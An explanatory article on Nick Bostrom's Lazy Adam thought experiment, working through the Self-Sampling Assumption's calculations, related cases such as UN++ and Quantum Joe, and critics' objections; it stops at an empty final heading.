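# Lazy Adam: Nick Bostrom's thought experiment on willing a deer to appear

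## What is the Lazy Adam case, and how does its calculation work?

Lazy Adam is a thought experiment in the philosophy of probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised to test a rule of reasoning he had proposed. In the story, Adam and Eve are the only people who have lived so far. They resolve to have a child, and through that child billions of descendants, unless a wounded deer limps past their cave that morning. Wounded deer rarely pass the cave, but if Adam follows the rule, he should be almost certain that one will, as if his decision could make it appear.

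The calculation uses the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), a rule under which a person reasons as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class, past, present and future. In Lazy Adam, this is the universal class, which contains all intelligent observers who will ever have existed. A person's birth rank is their place in the order of all human births, so Adam and Eve have ranks one and two.

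Bostrom (2001), in *The Doomsday Argument, Adam & Eve, UN++, and Quantum Joe*, used another story to address the worry that Adam shouldn't treat himself as a random sample when he knows exactly who he is. A machine creates one person in cell 1 of a dungeon and then tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the machine creates 99 more people, one in each of cells 2 to 100; if it lands tails, the machine stops. Someone who wakes in a cell without knowing its number gives tails a credence, or degree of belief, of 50%. She then steps outside and sees that she was in cell 1. This was certain on tails but had a probability of only 1% on heads, so her credence in tails should rise to 100/101, about 99%. Similarly, someone who draws ball number 1 from an urn can infer that the urn probably holds few balls, and the draw is still evidence about the urn even though she knows which ball came out.

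The best-known use of SSA is the Doomsday argument, which applies the same step to the whole human species. In Bostrom's example, about 60 billion people have lived before us, and the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Someone fairly hopeful about the future gives the smaller total a credence of 5%. By SSA, the probability of having our birth rank is one in 200 billion if the total is 200 billion, and one in 200 trillion if it is 200 trillion. Our rank is therefore a thousand times more probable if the total is small, which raises the 5% to 98%. The argument thus makes early extinction seem far more likely than the other evidence suggests.

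Bostrom's Adam and Eve stories grew out of the debate over this argument. *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption* traces them to a talk at a London conference on the Doomsday argument on 6 November 1998. Bostrom's 2000 doctoral dissertation at the London School of Economics, *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, calls the deer story "Hunting with willpower". The story became "Lazy Adam" in the 2001 *Synthese* paper and kept that name in *Anthropic Bias* (2002), which reused parts of the paper as chapter 9.

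### Three stories about Adam and Eve

The series opens with Serpent's Advice. Adam and Eve know that if Eve becomes pregnant, God will expel them from Eden and they will have billions of descendants. A serpent tells them not to worry. If Eve conceives, they will have been the first two of billions of people, which is a wildly improbable position. If she does not, they will have been the only two people ever, and their position was certain. Suppose that the ordinary chance of pregnancy is one half and that the descendants would number more than two billion. Given SSA, the chance that Eve conceives is then less than one in a billion. Bostrom adds that even if Eve had a huge pool of pregnancy statistics, gathered from human drones too impaired to count as observers, under SSA she would still have to regard the risk as nil. She appears to know in advance whether she will conceive, even though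 her biological evidence leaves this open.

In Lazy Adam, the couple now have a foolproof way of producing a child, perhaps by in vitro fertilisation, and Adam is tired of getting up every morning to hunt. He and Eve form the firm intention to have a child unless a wounded deer comes by. Adam can then rest and wait for an easy target. Unlike Eve in the first story, who only learned something surprising about her own body, Adam chooses an outside event that he wants and then has reason to expect it. Bostrom compares the deer's appearance to psychokinesis, the power to move things by will.

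In Eve's Card Trick, the event has already happened. Adam shuffles a deck in the morning. Later Eve, who has not touched the cards, decides she wants the top card to have been the queen of spades, and the couple resolve to have a child unless it was. They can be virtually certain of finding the queen when they look. The calculation is the same as for the deer because it doesn't depend on whether the event is in the past or the future, so Eve seems to have power over the past.

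### The calculation

Let *d* be the chance that a wounded deer appears that morning, given everything Adam knows about deer. Bostrom suggests one in ten thousand. Let *N* be the number of people who will ever live if no deer comes, counting Adam and Eve. If a deer comes, Adam and Eve will have no child, and the total stays at two.

Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence. In its odds form, the new odds on a hypothesis equal the old odds multiplied by a ratio: the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Adam's evidence is that he is one of the first two people. If the deer comes, this was certain, since there will never be anyone else. If it stays away, SSA gives the evidence a probability of 2/*N*. Hence

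odds on a deer = *d*/(1 − *d*) × *N*/2.

With *d* at one in ten thousand and *N* at two billion, the old odds are 1 to 9,999 and the multiplier is one billion. The new odds are about 100,000 to 1 in favour of the deer, a credence of about 99.999%. The deer would be more likely than not if *N* were anything above about 20,000 people.

Using Adam's exact rank instead of "one of the first two" would give the same result. The probability of being the first person is 1/2 if only two people ever live and 1/*N* otherwise, so the ratio is again *N*/2. Bostrom (1996) makes the same point about the Doomsday argument in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*.

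If Adam has formed no such intention, the size of the future population doesn't depend on whether a deer appears. His early position is then equally probable either way, so the multiplier is 1 and his credence that a deer will come stays at one in ten thousand. Because only his intention makes the difference between this credence and near certainty, he seems to have power over the deer, although Bostrom denies that he has any.

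### Repeating the trick

Bostrom says Adam can repeat the procedure every morning and should expect a deer each time. This works only if the number of threatened descendants grows very fast. Suppose that Adam plans a series of mornings from the start, that the deer's movements on different mornings are independent, and that a single morning without a deer leads to the child and the same two billion people. The chance of a deer on all *k* mornings is then *d* to the power *k*, which replaces *d* in the formula.

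| Mornings planned | Prior chance of a deer every time | Adam's credence if *N* is 2 billion | *N* needed for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10⁴ | 99.999% | about 20,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 10⁸ | 91% | about 200 million |
| 3 | 1 in 10¹² | 0.1% | about 2 trillion |
| 10 | 1 in 10⁴⁰ | practically zero | about 2 × 10⁴⁰ |

Bostrom's figure for two mornings is too low. The dissertation, the draft of the *Synthese* paper and the book all give the number of offspring that Adam must intend as "at least on the order of ten million". With ten million people, his credence in two deer would be only about 5%, and he needs about 200 million to reach even odds. The figure for ten mornings, 10⁴⁰, is within a factor of two of the formula's result. The error doesn't affect the argument, because the story can include any number of descendants.

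If Adam plans too many mornings for the number of people at stake, he should not expect a deer even on the first. Mallah (2000), in *RE*, a mailing-list reply to Bostrom, observed that an Adam who tried the trick too often would have to reproduce eventually, and that if he knew this he would not expect it to work even once. The formula gives the same result. With three mornings planned and two billion people at stake, Adam's credence that a deer will come on the first morning is also only about 0.1%. He is almost sure that no deer will appear on one of the mornings. Whichever morning that is, he will have been an early human among billions, so his birth rank no longer favours a deer on the first.

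If Adam sincerely believed each morning that this attempt would be his last, he would calculate a probability of 99.999% every time. But by trying again, he would show that the previous day's calculation had relied on a false belief about his own plans.

### What the result depends on

The most delicate assumption is that a child would lead to a huge species. Bostrom notes that Adam and Eve must be extremely confident of this. Suppose Adam allows a 1% chance that, if he has a child, the family will die out after only ten people have lived. In that case, his probability of being among the first two would have been one in five, which is unremarkable. By the same formula, this small possibility cuts his credence in the deer from 99.999% to about 5%. Bostrom grants that a real Adam might wonder whether a message from God was authentic, or whether he was dreaming. But he suspects that more realistic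 numbers would only make the strangeness harder to see, because smaller shifts in probability would remain.

Adam must also expect to stay childless if the deer comes. The original story leaves this open, since the couple will have a child "unless a wounded deer limps by their cave". Bostrom later writes that they decide to have a child if and only if no deer appears, and the calculation needs this stronger reading. But Adam does not have to be certain that he would stay childless. If he thought it 90% likely that he would have the child later even if the deer appeared, with the same two billion people to follow, the odds in favor of the deer would still be about 10,000 to 1. The effect would vanish only if he were practically sure of having the child in any case.

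The calculation works only if Adam's reference class includes the future people. If the class held only the people alive that morning, he would be certain to be one of its first two members whether or not a deer appeared, and the multiplier would be 1. The calculation also leaves out the Self-Indication Assumption, a rival rule that treats one's own existence as evidence for hypotheses with more observers.

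Then there must be no other observers, a condition that Bostrom calls the no-outsider requirement. Suppose that *K* observers exist elsewhere, on other planets for instance, whatever happens at the cave. With a deer the reference class has *K* + 2 members, and without one it has *K* + *N*. The probability of being one of the first two humans is 2/(*K* + 2) in the first case and 2/(*K* + *N*) in the second, so the multiplier *N*/2 becomes

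(*K* + *N*)/(*K* + 2).

With no outsiders, the multiplier is *N*/2 again. With two billion descendants at stake, about 200,000 outsiders bring the odds on the deer down to even, and a million bring Adam's credence down to 17%. When *K* is very large compared with *N*, the multiplier is close to 1 and Adam's credence returns to about one in ten thousand. This is because a random observer is more likely to be human if there are many humans, so being human counts against the deer and almost cancels the evidence from being an early human. Bostrom asks readers to suppose that God, who gives Adam and Eve their information, is not an observer. Counting God as a single outsider would make little difference, since the multiplier would fall only from *N*/2 to about *N*/3.

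In the exchange with Mallah, Bostrom gave a more vivid case, in which a trillion planets each have their own Adam and Eve trying the trick. A deer turns up on about one planet in ten thousand. An Adam who knows this should not expect the trick to work, because all the couples are in the same position and very few get a deer.

Bostrom and Mallah disagreed over whether quantum mechanics implies that such outsiders exist. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome occurs in some branch of reality, so a deer appears in some branches and not in others. Mallah thought that an Adam who believed this should still give the deer its ordinary chance of appearing. Bostrom was less sure, since branches have different weights. An Adam who did not know the weight of the deer branch might still have reason to think it large, because more of the total weight would then lie with people in his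 situation. Mallah answered that there would also be branches where the weather was different, or where the first man's name was Jack, and that these would play the same role as inhabited planets. The thought experiment can avoid the question by stipulating that there are no such branches.

John Leslie, a philosopher and a leading defender of the Doomsday argument, told Bostrom that Eve should not dismiss the risk of pregnancy, because SSA reasoning works smoothly only if the relevant part of the future is already as good as determined. Bostrom thinks determinism is irrelevant to whether SSA applies. He adds that we can in any case judge SSA by what it would imply in a world known to be deterministic, where the deer calculation is the same.

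### The same shift as in the Doomsday argument

The calculation is the same as in the Doomsday argument, but with different numbers. Both compare a small total population with a large one, and the multiplier is the larger total divided by the smaller. For the human species in Bostrom's example, this is 200 trillion divided by 200 billion, or a thousand. For Adam, it is two billion divided by two, or a billion, so he can start from a prior of one in ten thousand and still end up nearly certain.

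The Doomsday argument and Lazy Adam differ in what keeps the total number of humans low. An asteroid or a nuclear war would do so by killing people, without anyone arranging it, so the Doomsday argument raises the probability of such catastrophes. Adam deliberately makes the total depend on an event he wants, the appearance of a deer. He could have picked a thunderstorm or a card instead, and SSA would have raised the probability of that. Both arguments infer population from birth rank in the same way, so an objection to Adam's expectation may also apply to the Doomsday argument.

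## Does the Self-Sampling Assumption give Adam power over the deer?

Suppose Adam forms his intention on some mornings, and a wounded deer limps past the cave on each of those mornings and no others. After ten such mornings, luck would be a poor explanation, and many people would conclude that Adam's will was moving the deer. Under SSA, Adam should expect a run like this if enough descendants are at stake. The objection is that anyone who accepts SSA must therefore accept psychokinesis.

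Bostrom mentions the possible answer that even a long run of coincidences need not reveal a cause, since that depends on the length of the run, the circumstances and one's theory of causation. He doesn't rely on this answer, and grants the critic for the sake of argument that such a run would mean Adam had powers of "anomalous causation", his term for paranormal influence. He argues that someone who accepts SSA should still think the scheme would have failed if Adam had tried it.

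### Adam and the outside observer

The calculation shows that Adam should expect a deer, but not that one will come, because a rational person can be wrong. Bostrom illustrates the difference with an intelligent observer who doesn't belong to Adam's reference class. (He wonders whether such an observer is possible, since the universal class contains every intelligent observer.) She knows about the deer, the intention and the billions of possible descendants. She lacks only Adam's indexical information, meaning information about who, where or when one is, such as "I am one of the first two people". Her credence that a deer will come, given that Adam has formed the intention, is one in ten thousand.

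Adam's credence is about 99.999%, yet neither of them has made a mistake in reasoning. They couldn't settle the matter by talking, either. If Adam told her that he was one of the first two humans, she would learn nothing, because she already knew that. Bostrom attributes the disagreement to their different information and says that at least one of them must be mistaken. The story doesn't determine which, since deer arrive on the right mornings in some possible worlds and not in others.

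### What would have happened if Adam had tried

Common sense goes further and holds that if a real first man had tried this, almost certainly no deer would have come. Bostrom agrees, and he concedes that we would have a strong reason to reject SSA if it forced us to give up this conviction. The conviction is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened if things had been different. To assess it, he uses a simplified version of the philosopher David Lewis's theory. On this theory, "if Adam had tried, the scheme would have failed" is true if the scheme fails in the possible world most like ours in which he tries. Likeness depends on the history of the world up to the moment of Adam's decision and on the laws of nature, but not on later events.

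Suppose Adam and Eve really lived and never tried the scheme. In our world, no wounded deer was on its way to the cave that morning. For one to arrive, the deer in the area would have had to be in slightly different places beforehand, so a world without the extra deer has a history closer to ours. Also, as far as we know, the laws of our world do not let intentions affect where deer go, and a world in which deer kept arriving whenever Adam willed it would need laws that did. The nearest world in which Adam tries the scheme is therefore one in which it fails.

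Bostrom thinks the argument from laws is perhaps the more decisive, but it applies only to a long run of deer. A single deer appearing one morning breaks no law, and if the movements of deer are partly a matter of chance, it could appear without any difference in the earlier history. For one morning, we can conclude only that the scheme would very probably have failed, with a one in ten thousand chance of success, which is also the common-sense view.

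### A sign of the deer

The counterfactual seems to create a puzzle for Adam. He can reason that if he forms the intention, a deer will come. If he doesn't, none will come, and it will also be true that none would have come if he had. His choice thus appears to settle whether the scheme works. Bostrom replies that these statements draw on two different bodies of information. Let *E* stand for Adam's forming the intention and *C* for the arrival of the deer. Then

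P_Adam(*C* | *E*) ≈ 1, while P_we(not *C* | *E*) ≈ 1.

The first is Adam's credence in a deer given the intention, and it takes into account that he is one of the first two people. The second is our credence that there was no deer, and it takes into account that we are not among the first two people and have never seen deer respond to anyone's intentions. The two credences belong to different people, so they don't contradict each other.

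Adam's choice still gives him information about the deer. But Bostrom points out that one event can be a sign of another without causing it, as a falling barometer is a sign of rain. Adam can likewise treat his intention as a sign that the deer will appear, without thinking that it makes the deer appear.

The barometer comparison is imperfect. A barometer falls before rain because both depend on air pressure, and anyone who keeps records can discover the connection. Adam's intention and the deer have no common cause, and the outside observer sees no connection between them. A car that won't start is a closer parallel. Suppose the only possible faults are a flat battery and an empty tank, and these are independent. A driver who fails to start the car and then finds the battery charged can infer that the tank is empty. The charged battery did not empty the tank, and someone who had not tried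 the key would learn nothing about the tank from the battery. Adam's intention and the deer are also independent, but together they determine how many people will ever live. His early birth rank is evidence that this number is small, and once he has formed the intention, it can be small only if a deer appears.

### Why Adam can't borrow our credence

Adam can follow all of this reasoning, so we might expect him to reach our conclusion. It is usually irrational to keep a belief when someone who knows everything you know and more has reached a different one. We seem to know everything Adam knows and more, at least about non-indexical facts.

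According to Bostrom, the difficulty is that Adam doesn't know that we will exist. He may know that any later people would be confident that the scheme failed. But these people are hypothetical to him, and he has no more reason to adopt their credences than any of the infinitely many others that someone might hold.

If Adam knew that we would exist, he should be certain that no deer would appear. We exist only if he has a child, and once he has formed the intention, he has a child only if no deer appears. His birth rank would also no longer be evidence that a deer will appear, because he would already know that the total population was large. The people who could correct Adam will exist only if his scheme fails, so he can't assume they will exist.

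### UN++: a plan that people might carry out

The defence so far has relied on our being Adam's descendants, but in UN++, another of Bostrom's thought experiments, we might one day be in Adam's position ourselves. The year is 2100, and a world government called UN++ is so powerful and stable that it will certainly carry out whatever it decides. Astronomers expect a series of gamma-ray bursts, flashes of radiation from space, close enough to damage human settlements but not to destroy them all. Each possible burst has a 90% chance of happening. UN++ resolves that for each one that happens, it will build enough space colonies to multiply the total number of humans who will ever live by *m*.

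The calculation is the same as for the deer. SSA multiplies the odds against each burst by *m*, so the credence that a given burst will happen becomes

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1*m*).

With *m* = 900, this is about 1%. UN++ would multiply the population again for each burst on the list that happened, so it avoids the problem Adam had when he planned many mornings with a fixed number of descendants. If the bursts are independent, the credence that none of *n* bursts will happen is 1/(1 + 9/*m*) to the power *n*. For a list of ten, that credence started at one in ten billion.

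| *m* | Credence in each burst | Credence that none of ten happens | Multiplication of the population if all ten happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 0.1% | 3.5 × 10⁹ |
| 81 | 10% | 35% | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ |
| 900 | 1% | 91% | 3.5 × 10²⁹ |
| 9,000 | 0.1% | 99% | 3.5 × 10³⁹ |

The last column shows why Bostrom doubts that the plan is feasible. The list might have to be long before anyone would see a cause behind the missing bursts, and the number of people UN++ must be ready to create rises steeply with the length of the list. Bostrom sets this doubt aside to give the critic the best possible case.

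The critic can then argue that we are able, at least in principle, to set up UN++ and have it adopt the plan. If we did, SSA would give us good reason to think that we had prevented the bursts. So if SSA is right, we already have the power to prevent them. Since that is absurd, the critic concludes, we should reject SSA.

Bostrom accepts both premises for the sake of argument but rejects the inference. The premises are consistent with the claim that, if we don't adopt the plan, it is false that the bursts would have failed to occur if we had adopted it. By contrast, someone with the ordinary power to open a window who leaves it shut can truly say that it would have opened if she had pushed it.

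The critic has confused a conditional probability with a counterfactual, and the two can differ widely. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is almost certainly true, since somebody shot Kennedy. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is much more doubtful, since it requires a second assassin. In UN++, the conditional probability is high only because it takes our birth rank into account. Bostrom suggests that counterfactuals should depend only on non-indexical facts, especially if we want to use them to define causation, which is supposed to be objective.

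This reply works for people who have not adopted the plan, but it is weaker for officials who have. Bostrom concedes that if we were certain that UN++ existed and would stick to its plan, and that all the other conditions held, SSA would give us reason to expect the bursts to fizzle out. On his worst-case assumption, we would then also have reason to believe in anomalous causation.

### Should UN++ adopt the plan?

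Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news about how things will turn out. With *m* = 900, news that UN++ had adopted the plan would lower the credence in each burst from 90% to 1%. If the bursts are harmful enough to outweigh the plan's drawbacks, an evidential decision theorist who accepts SSA should adopt it. By the same reasoning, Adam should rest and wait for the deer.

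Causal decision theory assesses an action by what it would bring about. If the missing bursts would not count as an effect of the plan, the plan achieves nothing and UN++ should reject it. The case is harder if a long run of missing bursts would count as an effect. UN++ must then decide without knowing whether it has any power over the bursts, and its best evidence is the decision it is about to make. If it expects to adopt the plan, it has reason to think it has the power and should adopt it, but if it expects not to, it has reason to think it lacks the power and should not. Bostrom concludes that UN++ should choose whatever it initially guesses it will choose, and calls the problem "somewhat degenerate".

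The guess doesn't have to be above 50% for this to happen. Suppose that the bursts will do 90 units of expected harm if not stopped, that the plan's drawbacks amount to 9 units, and that UN++'s credence in its own power equals its credence *r* that it will adopt the plan. The expected benefit of adopting the plan is 90*r*, which exceeds the drawbacks if *r* is above 10%. A government that starts with a guess of 15% should therefore lean towards the plan, which raises its guess and strengthens the case further. The same process will lead a government that starts at 5% to reject the plan.

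Philosophers call this kind of problem decision dependence, a term that Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, connects with work by Allan Gibbard and William Harper and by Brian Skyrms. Bostrom compares UN++ with his Meta-Newcomb problem, in which a tentative decision undermines itself. You may take either box B alone or both B and box A, which contains $1,000. A reliable predictor puts a million dollars in B if and only if you take B alone. The predictor acts either before you choose, based on a prediction, or afterwards, based on seeing your choice. A second reliable predictor tells you that either you will take both boxes and the first predictor will act afterwards, or you will take only B and the first predictor has already acted.

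A causal decision theorist who expects to take both boxes should conclude that her choice will determine what is in B, so she should take B alone. But if she expects to take B alone, its contents are already fixed, and she should take both. Her deliberation never settles, while UN++'s deliberation settles on whichever option it started near.

An evidential decision theorist also faces the objection that the plan looks like a waste from the outside observer's point of view, since each burst still has a 90% chance of happening. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024), an essay on the website LessWrong, replies to objections of this kind, though it deals with bets made by a person who loses her memory between awakenings. An agent who could have committed to a policy before learning her position might have reason to keep to it, but without such a commitment, the essay argues, she should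 act on her current beliefs. UN++ has known its citizens' birth ranks from the start, so it never occupied the outside observer's position.

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, avoids the choice between SSA and its rivals by working only with ordinary probabilities and the agent's values. He leaves UN++ to a later paper, but his treatment of the Doomsday argument can be extended to it. Each burst still has a 90% probability. A government that cares about average welfare could favour the plan without believing that it makes the bursts less likely, because the harm from a burst counts for less when averaged over 900 times as many people.

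Bostrom doesn't think we can use the right decision for UN++ to determine whether SSA is true. Supporters of SSA will say that whatever it implies is rational, and critics will dispute this, so either side would be assuming what it set out to prove.

### Could the influence run backwards?

In Eve's Card Trick, the couple's intention seems to affect a card that Adam shuffled earlier in the day. The physicist Ken Olum treated such apparent backward causation as an objection to SSA. In *Is Many Likelier Than Few?*, Ćirković replies that backward causation is objectionable only where "bilking" is possible, meaning that someone could use the earlier effect to prevent its later cause. For example, a time traveller who kills his own ancestor prevents the journey that led to the killing. Ćirković holds that bilking is impossible in the cases raised against SSA, because nothing we infer from the number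 of future observers removes a condition for their existence.

He has future observers in mind as the supposed cause. In Eve's Card Trick, the supposed cause is the couple's intention, and bilking looks easy there. A machine could read the top card and stop Eve from forming the intention whenever the card was the queen of spades, so the intention would never occur together with the queen. This would refute the idea that her intention retroactively determines the card, but not SSA, because Eve, if she knew about the machine, would treat her own intention as proof that the queen was not on top.

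Ćirković's second reply fits better with Bostrom's analysis. Olum appeals to the intuition that the chance of an event should not depend on its consequences. Ćirković answers that this intuition concerns physical chances, whereas SSA changes credences that reflect our ignorance. On this view, Eve's credence that the card is the queen can rise without anything having influenced the card.

### What Adam would still believe

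Bostrom's analysis explains why we can accept SSA without believing that Adam has any power over deer, but it leaves Adam's own beliefs as strange as before. Pereira (2020), in *An Argument for the Non-Arbitrary Existence Hypothesis using Anthropic Reasoning*, describes a variant in which Adam and Eve will have a child unless the fifth decimal of pi is 7. If Adam starts with a credence of one in ten that the digit is 7, and having a child would lead to two billion people, his odds on a 7 rise to about 100 million to 1. Nobody would suspect Adam of having changed pi, so the question of power hardly arises. But the digit is 9, so he is almost certain of something that a short calculation would refute.

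Over a long enough series of mornings, SSA would also lead Adam to conclude that he is causing the deer to come. Suppose he starts with a credence of one in a trillion that his intentions can summon deer without fail, and he plans ten mornings, with the first failure leading to two quadrillion people. Without the power, the chance of ten deer in a row is 1 in 10⁴⁰. SSA multiplies the odds in favour of any history without a child by 10¹⁵, half the number of people at stake. This raises the odds that he has the power from one in a trillion to about 1,000 to 1 in favour, while ten deer by luck remain extremely improbable. On a single morning, however, luck is a far better explanation than psychokinesis, and Adam can regard his intention as merely a sign that a deer will come.

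Bostrom similarly notes in a footnote about UN++ that, with enough people at stake, SSA would overturn any degree of confidence in current physics short of certainty. He also accepts that Adam and Eve would be rational to believe in the coincidences and in the powers behind them, even though they would be mistaken.

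## Is Adam's expectation a reason to reject the Self-Sampling Assumption and the Doomsday argument?

Even if Adam has no power over the deer, SSA still tells him to expect one, and some critics think this is enough to refute the rule. Their objection runs as follows:

1. If SSA is correct and the reference class is universal, Adam should be almost certain that a deer will come once he has formed his intention.
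2. He should not be almost certain of this.
3. So SSA with the universal reference class is false.
4. The Doomsday argument relies on the same rule, so it loses its support.

Since 3 follows from 1 and 2, a defender of SSA has to reject 1 or 2. The step to 4 is less secure, because the Doomsday argument might still work under a narrower rule. Bostrom writes only that modifying SSA "may pull the rug from under" it. If the argument did fail, our birth rank would give us no reason to expect an early end, but that wouldn't show that humanity will last.

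Anyone who rejects SSA also has to replace it. Bostrom argues that cosmologists need something like SSA, because in a large enough universe somebody will make almost any observation by accident. We measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation as 2.7 kelvin. A theory on which the true value is 3.1 also predicts that a few unlucky observers somewhere will measure 2.7. Our measurement counts against that theory only if we can assume that we are probably not among those unlucky few, which SSA lets us do.

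### Was Adam just unlucky?

Bostrom first replies that any rule of probability will mislead some people in unusual positions, and that the first two humans are in a very unusual position. He compares them with prisoners in a case he calls the Dungeon. Each of a hundred prisoners is in a separate cell and can't see its outside, which is blue for ninety cells and red for ten. Under SSA, each prisoner should be 90% confident of being in a blue cell. If they all bet on blue, ninety win, compared with about fifty if they guess at random. The ten in red cells lose through bad luck, but the rule is still a good one.

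Bostrom concedes that Adam's case is more complicated, since Adam knows much more than the prisoners do and the number of people is itself in question. This makes it hard to count the winners. Suppose no deer comes and two billion people eventually live. If all of them bet that they are not among the first two, almost everyone wins, as in the Dungeon. But the later people know their approximate birth ranks and would win without SSA. Only Adam and Eve have to use SSA to predict a deer, and they both lose.

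SSA fares worse when the experiment is repeated. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum considers a coin toss after which God creates ten people in numbered rooms if the coin lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Under SSA, someone in one of the first ten rooms should be 99% confident of heads after a single toss. But if God tosses the coin many times and creates a new group each time, about half of the people in low-numbered rooms are there after tails, and under SSA each of them should have a credence in heads close to 50%. Leslie accepts this difference and denies that we should estimate probabilities by asking which bets would win most over endless repetitions. Olum thinks something must be wrong with a method whose odds are so far from those a bettor should accept.

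A supporter of SSA can answer that the repetitions add observers, so the repeated experiment is a different case from the single toss. But Bostrom also defends the prisoners' 90% by pointing out that someone who took part in many such experiments would be in a blue cell nine times out of ten. If repetition changes the case, SSA's supporters can't defend Adam's expectation in the same way.

### Should a credence depend on what would follow?

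Adelstein (2024), in *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, thinks the reply about unlucky users misses the point. Suppose a theory implied that people who feel lucky should be 90% confident that a coin will land heads. We would reject it because feeling lucky is no reason for that confidence, not because some of those people would lose their bets. Likewise, the objection to Adam's confidence is that it is unreasonable given his evidence, whether or not a deer comes.

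This complaint rests on an intuition that the probability of a future event should not depend on its consequences. Olum illustrates it with a gambler who is about to throw fair dice and will spend any winnings on space colonies. If she has an even chance of winning, and the colonies would multiply the number of people who ever live by a thousand, SSA lowers her credence in winning from 50% to about 0.1%. Olum finds it absurd that her plans for the money should make her expect to lose.

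Ćirković replies that this intuition concerns only physical chances, but Adelstein answers that it was always about credence. We can reasonably believe in an improbable past event if it explains evidence we have now. It was improbable in advance that anyone would do what Alexander the Great did, but his existence explains the records we have. A future event can't explain anything we have already observed, so its consequences should not affect how confident we are that it will happen.

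This principle needs an exception. If a reliable oracle told Adam that he and Eve would be the last people, he should expect the deer because of what would follow if it stayed away. The oracle would have given him evidence about those consequences, and a supporter of SSA thinks that Adam's early birth rank also does so, though less directly. So the principle can't settle the dispute by itself, since the two sides disagree about whether birth rank is such evidence. Critics have to rely on our judgment of particular cases, and they have made the cases more extreme.

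Adelstein's version of the case leaves out Adam's intention. In it, a machine will guarantee a future with more people than Graham's number, a finite number too large to write out in digits, unless the next hundred hands in a poker game are all royal flushes. About one five-card hand in 650,000 is a royal flush, so the chance of a hundred in a row is roughly 1 in 10⁵⁸¹. Graham's number is so much larger than 10⁵⁸¹ that SSA still implies that the royal flushes are almost certain.

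The philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines someone who wakes up as the only person in the world and sees a boulder rolling towards a puppy. She can't reach the puppy, but she has a button that would create a trillion people, and she resolves to press it unless the boulder swerves. If the ordinary chance of a swerve is one in a million, SSA implies odds of about a million to one that the boulder will swerve.

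In Pereira's version, Adam will have a child unless the fifth decimal of pi is 7. The digit is not a future event or a matter of chance, so Adelstein's principle about future events doesn't apply, and neither do worries about physical chances. Yet Adam's near certainty that the digit is 7 seems no more reasonable than his confidence that a deer will appear. Pereira considers it worse, because a deer's appearance is unlikely but possible, whereas the digit could not have been different.

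### Quantum Joe and known chances

Adam's figure of one in ten thousand partly reflects his ignorance of where the deer are. In another of Bostrom's stories, Quantum Joe, the probability comes from physics. Joe, an amateur scientist, has discovered that he is the only observer so far. He builds a quantum device that outputs a digit from 0 to 9, each with a one in ten chance, and connects it to a machine that can make ten thousand clones of him. If the digit is 0, the machine will be destroyed, and there is no material left for Joe to reproduce in any other way. If it is any other digit, the machine will make the clones.

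The calculation is the same as Adam's. The odds on a zero start at 1 to 9. Joe was certain to be the first observer if he is the only one, but had a 1 in 10,001 chance of being first if there will be clones. This raises the odds on a zero to 10,001 to 9, or about 1,111 to 1, so his credence in a zero should be about 99.9%.

This appears to break a widely accepted rule, David Lewis's Principal Principle. Roughly, if you know that the objective chance of an event is 10%, your credence in it should also be 10%, unless you have what Lewis called inadmissible information. A reliable report from the future about the outcome would be inadmissible, for example. In the later version that Bostrom uses, the principle is

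P(*B* | *HT*) = Ch(*B* | *T*),

where *B* is the event, *H* the whole history of the world up to now, and *T* the complete theory of chance. P is a rational person's credence and Ch is the objective chance. Joe knows the relevant history and the physics, so it seems that his credence in a zero should be one in ten.

According to Bostrom, the Principal Principle doesn't apply, because Joe's birth rank is inadmissible information. The history *H* includes the fact that one observer has existed so far, but not the indexical fact that Joe is that observer. On Lewis's account, objective chances summarise patterns in the world's local facts, which don't include indexical facts. A chance therefore can't reflect Joe's position, and Bostrom concludes that Joe can accept both SSA and the principle.

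This shows that the two rules are consistent, but it doesn't show that Joe is right to expect a zero. Bostrom acknowledges that indexical information usually makes no difference to credences about known chances. SSA itself is the only reason to think that it matters here, so someone who doubts SSA can regard Joe's rank as irrelevant and keep a credence of 10%. Bostrom himself calls Joe's "second-guessing of quantum physics" deeply counterintuitive.

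The Principal Principle can also be used against the Doomsday argument. In *Doomsday and objective chance*, Thomas (2021) revises the principle to handle exceptional cases that arise because what could have been true differs from what might be true for all we know. Thomas argues that the revised principle defuses the Doomsday argument.

### Does the future have to be settled already?

Leslie's condition is that the relevant part of the future must be as good as determined. This lets him accept SSA and still reject the objection's first premise in a world governed partly by chance.

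Olum suggests a reason for this view. Suppose an experimenter puts people in rooms 1 to 10, and the person in room 10 then tosses a coin and calls it. If he calls it correctly, the experiment ends. If he is wrong, the experimenter fills another 990 rooms. She has promised you a place, with an equal chance of being in any room that will be occupied. Before the coin lands, she has to decide whether to put you in the first ten. If the outcome is still open, she doesn't yet know how many rooms will be occupied, so she can't keep her promise.

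If the outcome is determined and she can foresee it, she can keep the promise by putting you in one of the first ten rooms if the call will be correct, and in a random one of the thousand if it will be wrong. If you then find yourself in the first ten, you can be 99% confident that the call will be correct. But Olum points out that you have learned this because she used her foresight to choose your room. She couldn't give everyone the same promise, and Olum doubts that our position is anything like this.

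Bostrom denies that SSA requires any such process, and says we need not suppose that a time-travelling stork dropped each of us at a random point in history. This answers the practical difficulty about filling rooms, but it also means that the model doesn't support SSA. Bostrom's earlier point about deterministic worlds answers Leslie more directly, because in a deterministic world Adam should expect the deer even by Leslie's standard.

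Leslie's condition may not help much in an indeterministic world either. A wounded deer that will pass the cave in an hour is probably already nearby and moving towards it. By the time Adam forms his intention, its arrival may be almost determined, even if its location depended on chance earlier. In Eve's Card Trick the order of the deck is already fixed, and the digits of pi never depended on chance. Quantum Joe's device is the clearest case in which Leslie's condition would block the calculation.

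### Could anyone be in Adam's position?

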